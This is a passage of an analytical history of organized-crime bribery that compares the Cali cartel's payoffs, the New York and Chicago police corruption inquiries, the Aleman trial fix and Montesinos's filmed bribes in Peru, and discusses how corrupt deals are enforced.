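Gilberto Rodríguez fled Colombia during the crackdown that followed Lara Bonilla's murder, and in November 1984 Spanish police arrested him together with one of Medellín's leaders, Jorge Luis Ochoa. The United States asked for both men, but Colombia filed competing requests and a Spanish judge sent them to Colombia. People later accused the judge of taking a bribe. If he did, it may be the clearest case here of a bribe with no threat behind it, since the cartels' main forces were across the Atlantic. But the accusation is unproven, and any bribe could have come from either cartel.

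Rodríguez stood trial in Cali, where the judge refused to consider evidence from American drug agents and acquitted him. A prosecutor who worked on the case was sure there had been many bribes but had no proof, according to a 1989 Los Angeles Times report from Cali, *Unlike Their Medellin Brethren, They Shun Open Violence*. The city's police chief told the newspaper he had no order to arrest the brothers, who by then owned a national chain of drugstores and a professional football team, among other things. A Colombian reporter summed up their philosophy as "it is preferable to bribe than to kill".

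The Cali cartel organized its bribery much as a large company organizes lobbying. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug war* describes a changing staff of former legislators, governors and mayors who arranged meetings with serving politicians and let them know that the bosses were generous to friends. The cartel could also tap any telephone in Cali, and it monitored the hotlines on which people gave the police anonymous tips. This surveillance warned it of raids and must have made it easier to check whether officials were doing what they had been paid for.

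Neither cartel trusted politicians, but they dealt with betrayal differently. Assassins killed Senator Federico Estrada a few months after he refused to promote a law that Escobar wanted. The Rodríguez brothers usually responded to unreliable politicians by paying more. Rubio describes two lists they kept, one of friends tested over several years and one of "undesirable" politicians who were unreliable but necessary. A prosecutor explained that because politicians kept changing sides, the brothers bought as many members of Congress as they could, starting with the most influential. A group that needs 50 votes and has paid for 70 can lose 20 of them and still win, so it doesn't need to punish anybody. Buying extra votes is expensive, but the Rodríguez brothers could afford it.

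The Cali cartel's largest payments went to Ernesto Samper's 1994 presidential campaign. After Escobar's death, the cartel's leaders wanted to surrender quietly, serve short sentences and stay out of American prisons. According to the campaign's treasurer, Samper had already agreed the outline of a deal at a Madrid café the year before, with a journalist and a politician on the cartel's payroll. The cartel put about $1 million into the first round of the election and roughly $5 million into the second. The campaign had already exceeded the legal spending limits, which made the offer more attractive. In place of a receipt, the cartel's leaders obtained a signed list of how the campaign proposed to spend the money.

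### Proceso 8000

Samper won, but the deal leaked almost immediately, when one of the candidates gave the government recordings about the drug money. In April 1995 the prosecutor general, Alfonso Valdivieso, arrested a former senator and opened the investigation that Colombians call Proceso 8000 ("Case 8000"). *Proceso 8000*, an article from that year, describes its early stages. The main evidence was the accounts of Cali's Intercontinental Hotel, where cartel companies had paid politicians' bills. These companies had been set up during the 1994 election with very little capital, and huge sums had passed through them. Prosecutors sent files on nine serving or former members of Congress to the Supreme Court and added others as police raided more cartel properties. In July a cheque from a cartel company to Samper's treasurer surfaced, and the treasurer was in jail by the end of the month.

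That same summer, police searched Miguel Rodríguez's apartment while he hid behind a bathroom wall, and they found a list of 2,800 names. *Cali Raid Reveals List Of Backers*, in The Moscow Times, described the list as evidence of a payroll covering judges, members of Congress, mayors, governors, soldiers, police, journalists and athletes. The television programme that broke the story did not publish the names, and appearing in the cartel's papers was not proof of corruption. Prosecutors had already embarrassed an innocent actress, and they had been forced to drop their accusation against the national comptroller after he produced records of his hotel stay. But even if half of the people on the list were innocent, it would still be evidence of bribery on a scale nobody has documented for Medellín.

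Samper could not deliver what the cartel had paid for. Under pressure from the scandal and Washington, he acted against the cartel, and police captured Gilberto Rodríguez in June 1995 and his brother two months later. According to the Los Angeles Times, the president sent an emissary to apologize.

The Rodríguez Orejuela brothers still had some influence from prison. In 1996 Congress planned a debate on whether they had interfered with a vote on confiscating criminals' property. The brothers sent the debate's sponsor a copy of a letter in which he had thanked a known trafficker for campaign money, and told him they had documents about other public figures too. But Colombia restored extradition in 1997 and eventually sent both brothers to the United States. Cali had needed written records to manage so many officials, and those records became the basis of the case against it.

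### How peaceful was Cali?

The Cali cartel was less violent than Escobar, but it also killed people. The Los Angeles Times describes a small team of assassins who enforced discipline among employees and killed anyone the bosses considered a security risk. They usually put the bodies in the Cauca River and did most of their contract killing outside the city limits. In his youth, Gilberto Rodríguez had also led a gang that kidnapped people for money. The cartel's known victims were mostly rivals, employees and people who knew too much, rather than judges and ministers, and few of them would have appeared in the newspapers that Lessing's coders read.

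The Cali cartel fought Escobar openly. The two groups had fallen out by the late 1980s. By 1989, police had counted 47 of the brothers' drugstores that Medellín had dynamited. Cali paid more than $1 million for a team of British mercenaries to hunt Escobar. It also helped fund the Pepes ("People Persecuted by Pablo Escobar"), vigilantes who tortured suspected informants and murdered Escobar's associates, including his main lawyer and the lawyer's son. Rubio puts the death toll of those months at about 3,000. The Colombian and American governments were also pursuing Escobar, and Lessing considers the cooperation of Cali and its allies decisive in bringing him down.

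Cali's services to the state included violence on the state's behalf and information from the cartel's intelligence network. A group without gunmen could have supplied the information but not the violence.

The Cali cartel's violence came closer to politics after the government turned on it. Paredes Restrepo (2003), in *Transformaciones e interacciones del narcotráfico desde la práctica de la violencia*, lists several selective murders from this period, including that of Elizabeth Montoya de Sarria, a potential witness who had links to Samper's campaign. Paredes Restrepo calls Cali's usual method "seductive" violence, meaning that the cartel relied on bribes, favours and blackmail, but also that the people it approached imagined what a drug cartel might do to them. Officials who had watched Escobar's war on television knew the danger without being told, so Cali used little violence against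 them, though it was capable of much more.

### Did Medellín's murders make Cali's bribes cheaper?

In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, a threat lowers the bribe an official will accept, regardless of who would carry it out. If he would want 10 to do a favour without any threat, and fear of Medellín's gunmen lowers that by 5, Cali can bribe him with 5 without hiring assassins.

The Medellín and Cali cartels were at war, but they made a truce to defeat extradition in the constitutional assembly of 1991. Cali paid for campaigns and bribed delegates, while Medellín carried out kidnappings. A delegate who voted for a ban on extradition could therefore expect money from Cali and safety from Medellín. Each cartel has since been credited with the result, but nobody knows how much each contributed, or what bribes the delegates would have demanded if Escobar had not been holding hostages.

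This help from Medellín was limited to causes the cartels shared. Escobar had no reason to punish a Cali judge for convicting Gilberto Rodríguez, and by 1988 he would have welcomed the conviction. When Cali wanted an acquittal, officials had only Cali itself to fear. Medellín's violence also did Cali serious harm, since Lara Bonilla's murder had revived extradition in the first place and forced Gilberto Rodríguez to flee.

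Escobar's death is a rough test of whether Cali's influence depended on Medellín's violence, because it removed the violence while Cali's money stayed the same. Cali still financed a presidential campaign a few months later, which suggests that it didn't need Escobar for access to politicians. But it never received the lenient surrender terms it had paid for, and the Rodríguez brothers were in prison within two years. Officials may have become bolder once the kidnapping stopped, but it is at least as likely that the police and the Americans, who had been concentrating on Escobar, now had time for Cali. Cali had benefited from a kind of accidental conditional repression, in which the more violent cartel drew most of the enforcement, and it lost that advantage when Medellín was gone.

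### What two cases can prove

The Cali cartel fared better than Medellín. The Rodríguez brothers lived, and Paredes Restrepo finds that the cocaine business continued after their capture, whereas Medellín turned from a trading organization into a military one and then fell apart. The Rodríguez brothers' children also stayed in the trade, while Escobar's left it. The cartels' political outcomes were more alike. Each had helped to finance a president who later turned on it, and each lost its leaders about a decade after Lara Bonilla's murder.

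Cali's advantage is hard to credit to bribery alone, because the cartels did not choose their methods at random. The Rodríguez brothers had drugstores and a bank, so they had more to lose from a war. Escobar lived partly on money he extorted from other traffickers, and his cartel was second only to the FARC in kidnappings. Rubio suggests that groups with income from extortion and kidnapping tend to threaten politicians as well. He also gives weight to personality, since Escobar wanted to be a public figure and the brothers, for most of their careers, did not.

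The two cases aren't independent either. Medellín bombed Cali's shops, Cali paid people to kill Medellín's leader, and both operated under a constitution that they had corrupted together. Each cartel's fate depended partly on what the other did, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about which strategy works better. If Escobar had won the war between the cartels, historians might well be explaining why bribery fails without enough violence.

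The Cali cartel shows that a criminal group can corrupt a state, from its police stations up to a presidential campaign, without having to murder officials, and the Medellín cartel shows that terror can win concessions. Neither case settles whether a group with no gunmen could have done what Cali did, because Cali always had some.

The traffickers who came next mostly stayed out of politics. According to Rubio, they kept a low profile, often lived abroad, and hired protection and debt collection as needed instead of maintaining private armies. He thinks they did so partly because discretion had served Cali better than war had served Escobar. Their organizations were also smaller and more specialized, so a new law was less likely to affect every part of their business, and few of them had much reason to bribe a congressman.

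## Commissions of inquiry into police payoffs in Chicago and New York

For much of the twentieth century, gamblers in New York and Chicago paid policemen regular sums to leave them alone. Some of them had no way of hurting a policeman, so these payoffs are better evidence of what bribes do without the threat of violence than those of the Cali cartel, which always had gunmen in reserve. In both cities the payments grew into syndicated corruption, as they also did in Hong Kong.

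Most of the detail comes from official and civic inquiries. New York set up the Knapp Commission in 1970, after two policemen, David Durk and Frank Serpico, had complained about corruption without result and helped The New York Times prepare an exposé, according to EBSCO's *Knapp Commission*. For Chicago, the main source is the *Illinois Crime Survey* (1929), which includes a long part by John Landesco on organized crime. President Herbert Hoover also appointed a national commission in 1929, under the former attorney general George Wickersham, to study criminal justice under Prohibition, the ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. The Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) covered the whole country, so Landesco's account is the better source on how payoffs worked in one city.

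### How a New York pad worked

The Knapp Commission's star witness was William Phillips, a patrolman with 14 years' service. After one of its undercover agents caught him taking money, he worked for the commission, wearing a hidden transmitter and pretending to have a friend who wanted protection for a dice game. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Knapp Commission Hearings* (1971) preserves a radio broadcast of his testimony.

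Phillips described two kinds of payment. A "score" was a single bribe, such as one from a bar owner who wanted the police to arrest brawlers on the pavement because an arrest inside might lose him his liquor licence. A "pad" was a standing arrangement in which gamblers and other businesses paid every month and the officers in a unit split the money equally. Each man received between $400 and $1,500 a month, depending on how much illegal business there was in the area. In today's money, $1,500 in 1971 is worth about $12,000. Because each man's share grew with the pad, policemen encouraged new gambling operations to open in their area, and colleagues admired those who brought in business.

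Patrolmen did much of the collecting themselves. In one upper Manhattan precinct, the commander moved men from post to post so that nobody could build up a pad. But the gamblers there paid around the first of the month, so an officer needed the right post for only a few days to make about $150. He got that post by paying $5 to the roll-call man, who assigned the posts. On Sundays, patrolmen collected $2 or $3 from each grocer who broke the archaic Sunday trading laws. Phillips counted about 45 such shops in his patrol car's sector, which would have yielded roughly $90 to $135 a week.

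Detectives relied more on scores, but they also had a Christmas collection. A clerk kept the master list of hotels, bars and other businesses locked up, and gave each detective 10 to 15 places to visit. The detectives split the money equally and got $400 to $500 each, while the lieutenant and sergeants collected from their own list.

Senior officers cost more. A bookmaker whose testimony appears in Time's *Listen to the Mocking Bird*, from some years before the Knapp Commission, gave a full scale of payments that he called standard in the trade:

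| Who received it | Payment |
|---|---|
| Patrolman on the day beat | $3 a week |
| Patrolman on the evening beat | $2 a week |
| Radio-car crew | $40 a month |
| Sergeants | $15 a month for each betting room |
| Lieutenants | $50 a month for each betting room |
| Captains | $100 a month for each betting room |
| The division | $200 a month for each betting room |
| Chief inspector's office | $6,500 a month |

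He paid double at Christmas, and double again for any room that did unusually well. Phillips got similar quotes when some New Jersey racketeers asked him over golf to arrange protection for a dice game. The division wanted about $1,500, the borough command above it another $1,500, and the local detective squad $500 or $600. Phillips was to get a new Cadillac for arranging it, but the man who was going to run the game died of a heart attack.

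A newly assigned plainclothesman got no share of the payoffs for about two months while colleagues checked whether he was reliable, according to the Knapp Commission's report, as quoted by the John Jay College of Criminal Justice. He received the two months' money, between $800 and $3,000 by Phillips's figures, as severance pay when he left the division. This gave him a reason to stay friendly with his old unit after a transfer, when he might otherwise have felt free to talk.

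### Grass-eaters and meat-eaters

The commission called officers who hunted for bribes "meat-eaters", and those who only accepted payments they were offered "grass-eaters". Phillips was a meat-eater. In one assault case, he knew that the witnesses were too frightened to identify the suspect, so he put the suspect behind a one-way mirror, had the witnesses walk past, and told him that each one had recognized him. He then asked the suspect's friends for $5,000 and settled for $3,000.

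By his account, about ten of the 28 detectives in his squad went looking for scores, two or three refused to take part, and most of the others would take money if he handed it to them. These are one man's impressions, and a corrupt officer has some reason to think that everybody else is corrupt too. If they are roughly right, a gambler who wanted to be left alone could make his deals with the meat-eaters and needed the grass-eaters, who were most of the squad, only to take their share and keep quiet.

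Meat-eaters were also expensive for the people who paid them, because New York policemen often set the price, as in Lessing's model.

### What held it together

Phillips testified that he took money from men he called racketeers and hoodlums, and that he haggled with them as a salesman would. He described nobody threatening a policeman with violence. Yet the payments were regular and officers seldom informed on each other, so something other than such threats must have kept the arrangement stable.

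Control of postings probably mattered most. According to Phillips, a plainclothesman who wanted to stay honest was soon transferred because the others didn't trust him and wanted him gone. An officer who moved to a new precinct needed someone to vouch for him. When Phillips lost his detective's job for warning a bartender about two men from the police commissioner's office, a friend phoned the roll-call man at his next precinct to say he was "okay". Phillips then gave the roll-call man and his assistant $10 each.

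In the Dal Bó model, a transfer is a punishment because it cost the officer as much as $1,500 a month. The police carried out this punishment at no expense to the gamblers.

Shared guilt kept people quiet. The two or three detectives who refused scores still took their share of the Christmas money, so they could hardly report the squad without reporting themselves. Phillips was sure they would never inform on him. Honest officers were safe as long as they stayed out of the way. Phillips took nothing in his first year at the new precinct, told his partners they could do as they liked, and mentioned no trouble over it.

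Supervisors protected their share too. On his first day as a detective, Phillips found a bookmaker's records hidden in a car and got $1,000 for not making an arrest. His partners advised him to give it all to the lieutenant, who gave $130 back to each of them. After that, Phillips divided the money before the lieutenant saw it. The lieutenant used to say that his men could cut him short but not cut him out, and he checked on them. When Phillips agreed to let a man go for $500, the man borrowed $300 of it from the lieutenant, who could then see whether Phillips reported the full amount. Phillips still cheated him at other times, for example by telling him that the $3,000 from the assault case was $1,000.

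The grocers are a better example of a group that could hurt nobody than Phillips's gamblers, some of whom had violent friends. The grocers had no gunmen and no influence, and they got what they paid for every Sunday. But they only needed a policeman not to write a summons, which every policeman in the precinct was already selling. Their payments were closer to a small tax than to control over an official.

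### Chicago's gamblers and ward politicians

*Tennes as Vice Chief* (Landesco, 1929) describes how the gambler Mont Tennes ran much of the system in Chicago himself. By 1907 he controlled the wires that brought racing results to the city's bookmakers. According to a prosecutor's evidence from that year, the service cost $50 to $100 a day, plus half of the bookmaker's business. Gamblers understood that the price included protection from the police. Tennes's agents collected the money in cars with distinctive whistles, so that lookouts could wave them away if there was trouble.

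The police raided bookmakers who didn't subscribe. A senior policeman told the Chicago Daily News in 1916 that a gambling house needed to pay for protection just as a restaurant needed a city licence. A member of a rival syndicate testified in 1911 that the police raided paying houses only for show, and that the gamblers set up dummy switchboards for them to find. Tennes could therefore punish competitors through police raids that looked lawful. The gamblers also bombed each other, and three of the first six bombs of 1907 were meant for Tennes.

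Northwestern University's *Anti-Corruption Campaigns* explains that Chicago's mayor controlled the police department, and that choosing a police chief was one of the first important acts of any new administration. Aldermen and party bosses shared out the privileges in the wards. Witnesses in a 1911 inquiry named three politicians who each controlled vice in a section of the city. Another witness, the gambler turned reformer Harry Brolaski, gave a monthly scale of payoffs that ran from $25 for a poker game to $100 for a resort selling liquor. He said he had helped the police chief draw it up, though he was suing Tennes at the time.

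An officer who refused to cooperate might lose responsibility for policing gambling. Herman Schuettler, an assistant chief, had spent years raiding Tennes's rooms. In 1910 a reorganization gave that job to the district captains, and according to the Chicago Tribune bookmaking revived immediately. Tennes telephoned a police official to ask what had become of his "raiding brigade". Schuettler still became acting chief in 1917, after a grand jury indicted his predecessor, Charles Healey, for bribery. Healey was never convicted.

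Prohibition gave the gangs far more money to spend. The Spectator (1961), in a popular history, puts the hush money of the gang led by Johnny Torrio and Al Capone at $30,000 a week, much of it paid over a counter on Fridays to a queue of policemen, city officials and Prohibition agents. Nobody audited that figure. The gang's dependence on City Hall is better documented. After a reforming mayor, William Dever, took office in 1923, his police chief closed some 200 downtown betting rooms within a year, and Capone built up his gambling business in the suburbs. William Hale Thompson returned as mayor in 1927, with a substantial contribution from Capone, according to people close to Capone. Capone then moved back into the city, and his syndicate's spokesman offered gamblers a guarantee against police interference for 25 percent of their earnings.

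Frank Loesch, a Chicago lawyer who sat on the Wickersham Commission, complained in 1930 that nobody could convict a noted criminal with money, because "the police are under political control". According to *Gangsters' Rule*, a newspaper report of the speech in Papers Past, he also called the 1928 election Chicago's first honest one in 45 years.

### Force on election day

Because protection came through the mayor and the state's attorney (the county prosecutor), gangs had an interest in who won those offices. The *Illinois Crime Survey*, quoted at length in *Election Administration*, a study of American voting, describes election fraud as one of the ways gangsters repaid politicians for favours. It also found that, in every investigation since 1900, the police had tolerated the fraud because politicians had power over their jobs.

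Much of this fraud needed no violence. At a judicial election in June 1927, officials in one precinct returned 126 ballots although only 26 people had voted. But in the Republican primary of April 1928, gangs allied with Thompson and the state's attorney, Robert Crowe, used force openly. Before the vote, bombs hit the homes of Crowe's challenger and of a senator who opposed the two men. On election day, gunmen beat and kidnapped poll watchers and locked more than a dozen men in an empty apartment. Others shot and killed Octavius Granady, a black candidate for committeeman in the Twentieth Ward. A court acquitted four policemen and three gangsters of his murder, according to Illinois Periodicals Online.

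Voters turned out in large numbers and the Crowe-Thompson ticket lost. So the most violent attempt to secure protection failed, although the Tribune thought the margin had been narrow.

The gang used this force against voters, candidates and poll watchers, while a policeman could collect his money every Friday without being threatened. His safety still depended partly on violence, because the gang's gunmen helped elect the people who appointed his chief. Money might have had the same effect. Tennes was not accused of kidnapping voters, but his former partner alleged that he had put $20,000 into a single mayoral election.

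Chicago's gangs sometimes attacked officials, apparently when a bargain had broken down. In January 1928, after Capone had lost his favoured position, bombs went off three minutes apart at the homes of two of Thompson's allies, one of them the city comptroller, who had once been police chief. Gamblers took the bombings as a protest from Capone's followers. In 1926, gunmen killed William McSwiggin, an assistant state's attorney. Northwestern University's *1926* calls it a gangland murder.

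### What the commissions could not find out

Insiders usually talked only after someone had caught them or after they had quarrelled with their partners. WNYC's *Knapp Commission Hearings, Tape 11* (2000) records that, besides Phillips, the Knapp Commission won over an officer whom a tow-truck driver had implicated. In Chicago, Tennes's partner Timothy Murphy sued him in 1911 and accused him of bribing police on a large scale. The two men settled that December, and Murphy wrote to several governors that he had made his charges out of revenge. Either the charges or the letters could be false.

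The evidence was also weaker at each higher rank. Phillips had paid his own lieutenant, but he had only a colleague's word for what the borough command would charge. He had seen a list of Christmas payments to senior officers, including the chief of detectives, but admitted that the clerk who wrote it could have kept the money. In *The Knapp Connection*, a review of the commission's report in The Village Voice, Adam Walinsky complained that the report recounted episodes of corruption without assessing who was responsible, and that it was gentle with Howard Leary, the police commissioner until 1970. Leary had sat on the panel that the mayor first appointed to investigate the police. Ed Koch, a later mayor, recalled in an interview published by Columbia University that he had called this ridiculous, and that an outside commission then replaced the panel.

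Several police officials lost their jobs because of Chicago's 1911 inquiry, but it barely mentioned Tennes. In 1916 a federal judge, Kenesaw Mountain Landis, questioned Tennes himself, along with his managers and his bookkeeper. Tennes refused to answer, but the bookkeeper admitted that Tennes owned a dozen or more betting rooms. Landis could go no further, because sending racing news between states was not a crime and local gambling was outside his jurisdiction. The manager of Tennes's news bureau also gave the court the bureau's expenses for one month, which came to $17,238. About half had gone on "information" and "miscellaneous", and no witness explained who had received the money.

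## Recordings, ledgers and confessions about brokers and blackmail

New York's policemen could enforce their bargains because colleagues could get a man who broke ranks transferred. A defendant who wants one acquittal from one judge has no such way to enforce a deal, so the two face what economists call hold-up. If he pays in advance, the judge can still convict him, and if he promises to pay afterwards, the judge may never get the money.

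Lawful business partners seldom sue each other, because a lawsuit is expensive and usually ends the relationship, but they know that they could. Lambsdorff and Teksoz (2002), in *Corrupt Relational Contracting*, point out that corrupt partners cannot sue and that their deal never quite ends. Years after the favour, each still knows something that could ruin the other. Lambsdorff (2007) argues that legal penalties influence corrupt people less than the fear of being cheated by a partner or becoming known as unreliable.

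### Ways to make a corrupt deal hold

The simplest way to keep a bribed official from cheating is to keep dealing with him. Suppose he receives $10,000 a month and expects to stay in his post for two more years. If he cheats, he gives up $240,000, so a one-off offer of $50,000 from somebody else shouldn't tempt him. In his last three months the same offer should tempt him, because he has only $30,000 left to lose. Regular payments therefore suit a smuggler who crosses the same border post every week, but do little for a defendant who needs a single verdict.

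Reputation fills some of the gap, since an official who cheats one client may lose others. Lambsdorff and Teksoz note that a reputation for honesty is therefore valuable in corrupt business too. But clients have to hear about the cheating, and secrecy makes that difficult.

A broker reduces the risks that secrecy creates for someone paying a bribe. He brings many clients to the same official, who would lose all of them by cheating one, and he knows which officials take money, so the client doesn't risk propositioning an honest one. *Corruption and hold-up* (Samuel and Mishra, 2012) mentions an argument that getting rid of middlemen would make corruption harder for this reason. A broker with a lawful profession can also disguise the payment. The economist George Stigler suggested in 1971 that so many politicians were lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so money paid to a congressman's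 firm needs no explanation.

The partners can also secure a deal with hostages, things a partner would lose by breaking it, such as a part payment in advance or a secret. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagines a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. Schelling suggests that the victim's best move is to confess to something that exposes him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, to do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. Gambetta, in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), similarly describes criminals exchanging compromising information as hostages.

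Finally, someone outside a corrupt deal can enforce it. Vannucci (2015), in *Three paradigms for the analysis of corruption*, distinguishes this from enforcement by a person's own sense of guilt or by the people he deals with. Della Porta and Vannucci (2012) devote a chapter of *The Hidden Order of Corruption* to mafias that enforce such deals. Fazekas, Sberna and Vannucci (2022) add that these groups make it easier to find a corrupt partner and agree on a price.

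People disagree about whether an outside enforcer has to be violent, even when they look at the same case. In 2012 police in Rome recorded Massimo Carminati, a veteran of far-right terrorism with links to an old city gang, explaining that he stood in a "middle world" where respectable people and criminals could meet. Businessmen and officials used his network to settle corrupt deals over public contracts. The network rarely needed violence, perhaps because his past frightened people enough. But in 2020 Italy's highest appeal court ruled that it was not legally a mafia and treated it as two separate organizations, one for crimes such as loan-sharking and extortion and the other for corruption.

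### How Robert Cooley fixed a murder trial

In September 1972 Harry Aleman shot William Logan dead as Logan walked to work in Chicago. Aleman was an enforcer for the Outfit, the city's main criminal organization, and made bookmakers pay it a "street tax". A grand jury indicted him for the murder in December 1976. Most of the evidence about what Aleman did next comes from a 1995 court hearing, which a federal appeals court summarized in *Aleman v. The Honorable Judges of the Circuit Court of Cook County* (published on FindLaw).

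| Person | Part in the deal | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Aleman | Defendant | His uncle paid, according to a fellow prisoner |
| Pat Marcy | First Ward political figure who ordered the fix | Passed the money on |
| Robert Cooley | Lawyer and former policeman who approached the judge | Received $3,000 |
| Frank Wilson | Judge who tried the case without a jury | Received $10,000 |

In February 1977 Marcy asked Cooley whether he had a judge who could take care of Aleman's case. Cooley told Wilson, a close friend, that the evidence was weak and an acquittal would be worth $10,000, a little over $50,000 in today's money. Aleman's lawyer, Thomas Maloney, had already objected to Wilson as prejudiced. Wilson agreed to the deal on condition that Maloney, who was also his friend, left the case, and Cooley gave him $2,500 in advance. In March the case came to Wilson, and the defence dropped its objection.

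Aleman told the bookmaker Vincent Rizza that the trial was "all taken care of". But the evidence was stronger than Cooley had said, and the prosecutors told Wilson that somebody had offered a witness $10,000 to lie. Wilson complained to Cooley that a "full circuit judge" was getting no more than a witness, and asked for more money. According to Cooley, Marcy refused to pay any more.

Wilson acquitted Aleman on May 24, 1977 and hurried out of the courtroom. Marcy then gave Cooley two envelopes, one with Cooley's $3,000 and one with the judge's remaining $7,500. Cooley delivered the judge's envelope in a restaurant men's room. According to When Corruption Was King, Cooley's account, he told the judge that he felt terrible but could do nothing about it, and Wilson then looked inside the envelope and asked if that was all he was going to get.

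Wilson failed to get more money in the middle of the trial, when he could still have sent Aleman to prison and the acquittal was going to cause far more public anger than he had expected. In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, when a favour becomes more damaging to the official, either the bribe or the threat has to rise, but Wilson's bribe didn't. He may have felt too committed to back out after taking the first $2,500, or he may have been undercharging from the start. He may also have felt threatened, because he had been listening to evidence that Aleman was a killer. Nobody testified to threatening him, though Marcy told Cooley that Wilson had "better do what he's supposed to do". Cooley didn't say that he had passed the remark on.

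The men who paid Wilson kept their word too, though he could not have forced them to pay the $7,500 after the acquittal. Cooley had good reason to make sure the judge got it, because he made his living from such deals. He later admitted to frequently bribing judges, prosecutors, clerks and sheriffs. One of the judges he dealt with was Adam Stillo. Judge Cummings, in upholding Stillo's racketeering conviction, recounted that the two first met at a party in 1976.

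Maloney himself became a judge in 1977 and served until he was indicted for bribery in 1991, according to a later opinion by Judge Sykes. Dal Bó and colleagues discuss him in considering whether a corrupt judge can extort money without criminals behind him. In their 2005 model, a judge who takes bribes gains by giving defendants who don't pay harsher sentences than they deserve, because later defendants will then pay more. They quote a law professor's observation that Maloney sentenced more people to death than any other judge in Cook County. The model shows that he had a motive for harsh sentencing, but the death sentences alone can't show that he acted on it.

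### How the deal came apart

The bribe stayed secret for nine years, until Cooley became an undercover informant for federal prosecutors in 1986. He later taped a conversation with Wilson about the bribe. In November 1989 an FBI agent visited the judge at his retirement home in Arizona and offered to play him the recording. Wilson declined to hear it and denied taking money. He ignored a summons to appear before a grand jury, and in February 1990 he shot himself in his backyard.

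Aleman thought he was safe because American law forbids retrying a person after an acquittal. Prosecutors indicted him again in 1993. The Illinois courts held that the rule against double jeopardy protects only people who have been in danger of conviction, and that Aleman never had been. A jury convicted him, and he received a sentence of 100 to 300 years.

Cooley had kept Aleman and Wilson apart so that neither had to trust the other or be seen with him, but this made Cooley the only person who could connect them directly. A broker who has arranged many deals can tell prosecutors about all of them.

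Cooley's evidence had weaknesses. The government was paying him $3,400 a month, and Rizza, who supported him, admitted to perjury. A nephew of the lawyer who replaced Maloney denied that his uncle had stayed at the hotel where Cooley claimed to have met him. The witness who was allegedly offered $10,000 told the FBI that nobody had offered her anything. But court records supported Cooley on a different point. Aleman had objected to Wilson as biased but accepted him ten weeks later, and his new lawyer had scheduled a murder trial within six weeks of joining the case. The judge at the 1995 hearing thought the bribery had been proved beyond reasonable doubt.

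### Montesinos's price list

Unlike Cooley, who described his deals from memory years later, Vladimiro Montesinos asked for receipts. He ran Peru's intelligence service, the SIN, under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, and bribed judges, politicians and the press to keep Fujimori in power. He had once been a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers, but by then he worked for the state and had a secret budget, influence over judges' and officers' careers, and death squads. His records therefore show how much it cost to bribe officials and what leverage a recording gives, but not how a non-state group operates.

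McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, pieced together his payments from 1998 to 2000 using receipts, video transcripts, testimony and interviews.

| Whom he paid | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Owners of the three main private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million |

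The figures for judges are the least certain, because McMillan and Zoido had to guess how often Montesinos paid them and how much he paid those for whom there were no receipts. Legislators, who officially earned about $4,500 a month plus expenses, often haggled. Montesinos complained that one congressman had turned down five thousand because he could spend it in a week, and ended up with twenty thousand.

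Montesinos paid television owners more than judges partly because the owners were richer, but mostly because they had more bargaining power. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and another five to stay in theirs and inform for him. With 69 opposition members to choose from, he could refuse anyone who asked too much. On the Supreme Court he needed only three of the five judges. But a single independent television channel could expose the whole scheme, so each owner could demand a large share of what silence was worth. The Rodríguez brothers in Cali also bought more congressmen than they needed, to limit each one's bargaining power.

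Peruvian courts presumably wouldn't have enforced these bribery deals, so Montesinos built enforcement into them. He mostly paid monthly. His contract with Channel 2 required the channel to give him a letter of credit equal to that month's payment of half a million dollars, which he would destroy once the channel had done what he wanted. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 percent a day. The contract named him only as "the Contractor", and he kept the only copy. Congressmen signed a receipt, a request to join Fujimori's party and a promise on their honour to take his instructions.

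Montesinos avoided threatening prominent people with death. When a subordinate suggested it for Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, he called the idea "madness". McMillan and Zoido treat this with caution, given the death squads, but think he had calculated that violence would scare off others he wanted to bribe. Ivcher said he turned down $19 million, and his channel broadcast reports on torture by the SIN. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a channel, and a friendly judge gave control to the minority shareholders. A criminal group would have needed control of the interior ministry to do this.

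### What the tapes did

Montesinos filmed his bribes and made sure the camera caught people accepting the cash. He told some of them about the filming. The films helped him keep track of what more than 1,600 people had promised, and they discouraged betrayal. They also protected him from President Fujimori, who could not dismiss him without risking his own ruin.

Montesinos's films of bribes incriminated him as well as the people he paid, so he could use them only if he was already ruined. Footage from cameras that SIN agents hid in a brothel did not have this drawback, and he reportedly used it to blackmail military officers.

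The bribery tapes ended Montesinos's career. His bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took one that showed him paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides, and opposition politicians played it at a press conference in September 2000. Montesinos ordered the television owners to give it little coverage and reminded them that if he was ruined, they were too. Channel N, a small cable station he had never bought, showed the tape over and over, and activists put up large screens in the streets. The bribed channels then began to show it as well, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it. Fujimori threatened to dismiss Montesinos, who answered that he could "set the prairie on fire". The threat had kept Fujimori loyal for years, but his government was already collapsing, and he fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

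### Blackmail without an office

Criminal groups have left a much thinner record of blackmailing officials. Victims who give in keep quiet, and those who refuse may have to confess to something in order to complain. One of the better examples is a letter the Rodríguez brothers sent from prison to a congressman, which mentioned documents about other public figures. It didn't save them from extradition. Escobar used a cheque and a video against the minister Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, but he released them instead of bargaining with them, and Lara Bonilla pursued him harder.

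Lambsdorff and Teksoz describe a slower way to trap an official. The official usually has more to lose from exposure than the briber, because he would lose his job for good. The briber is therefore generous the first time, and once the official accepts, the relationship becomes unequal. On this account, the bribe itself can give the group material for later blackmail, without surveillance or gunmen.

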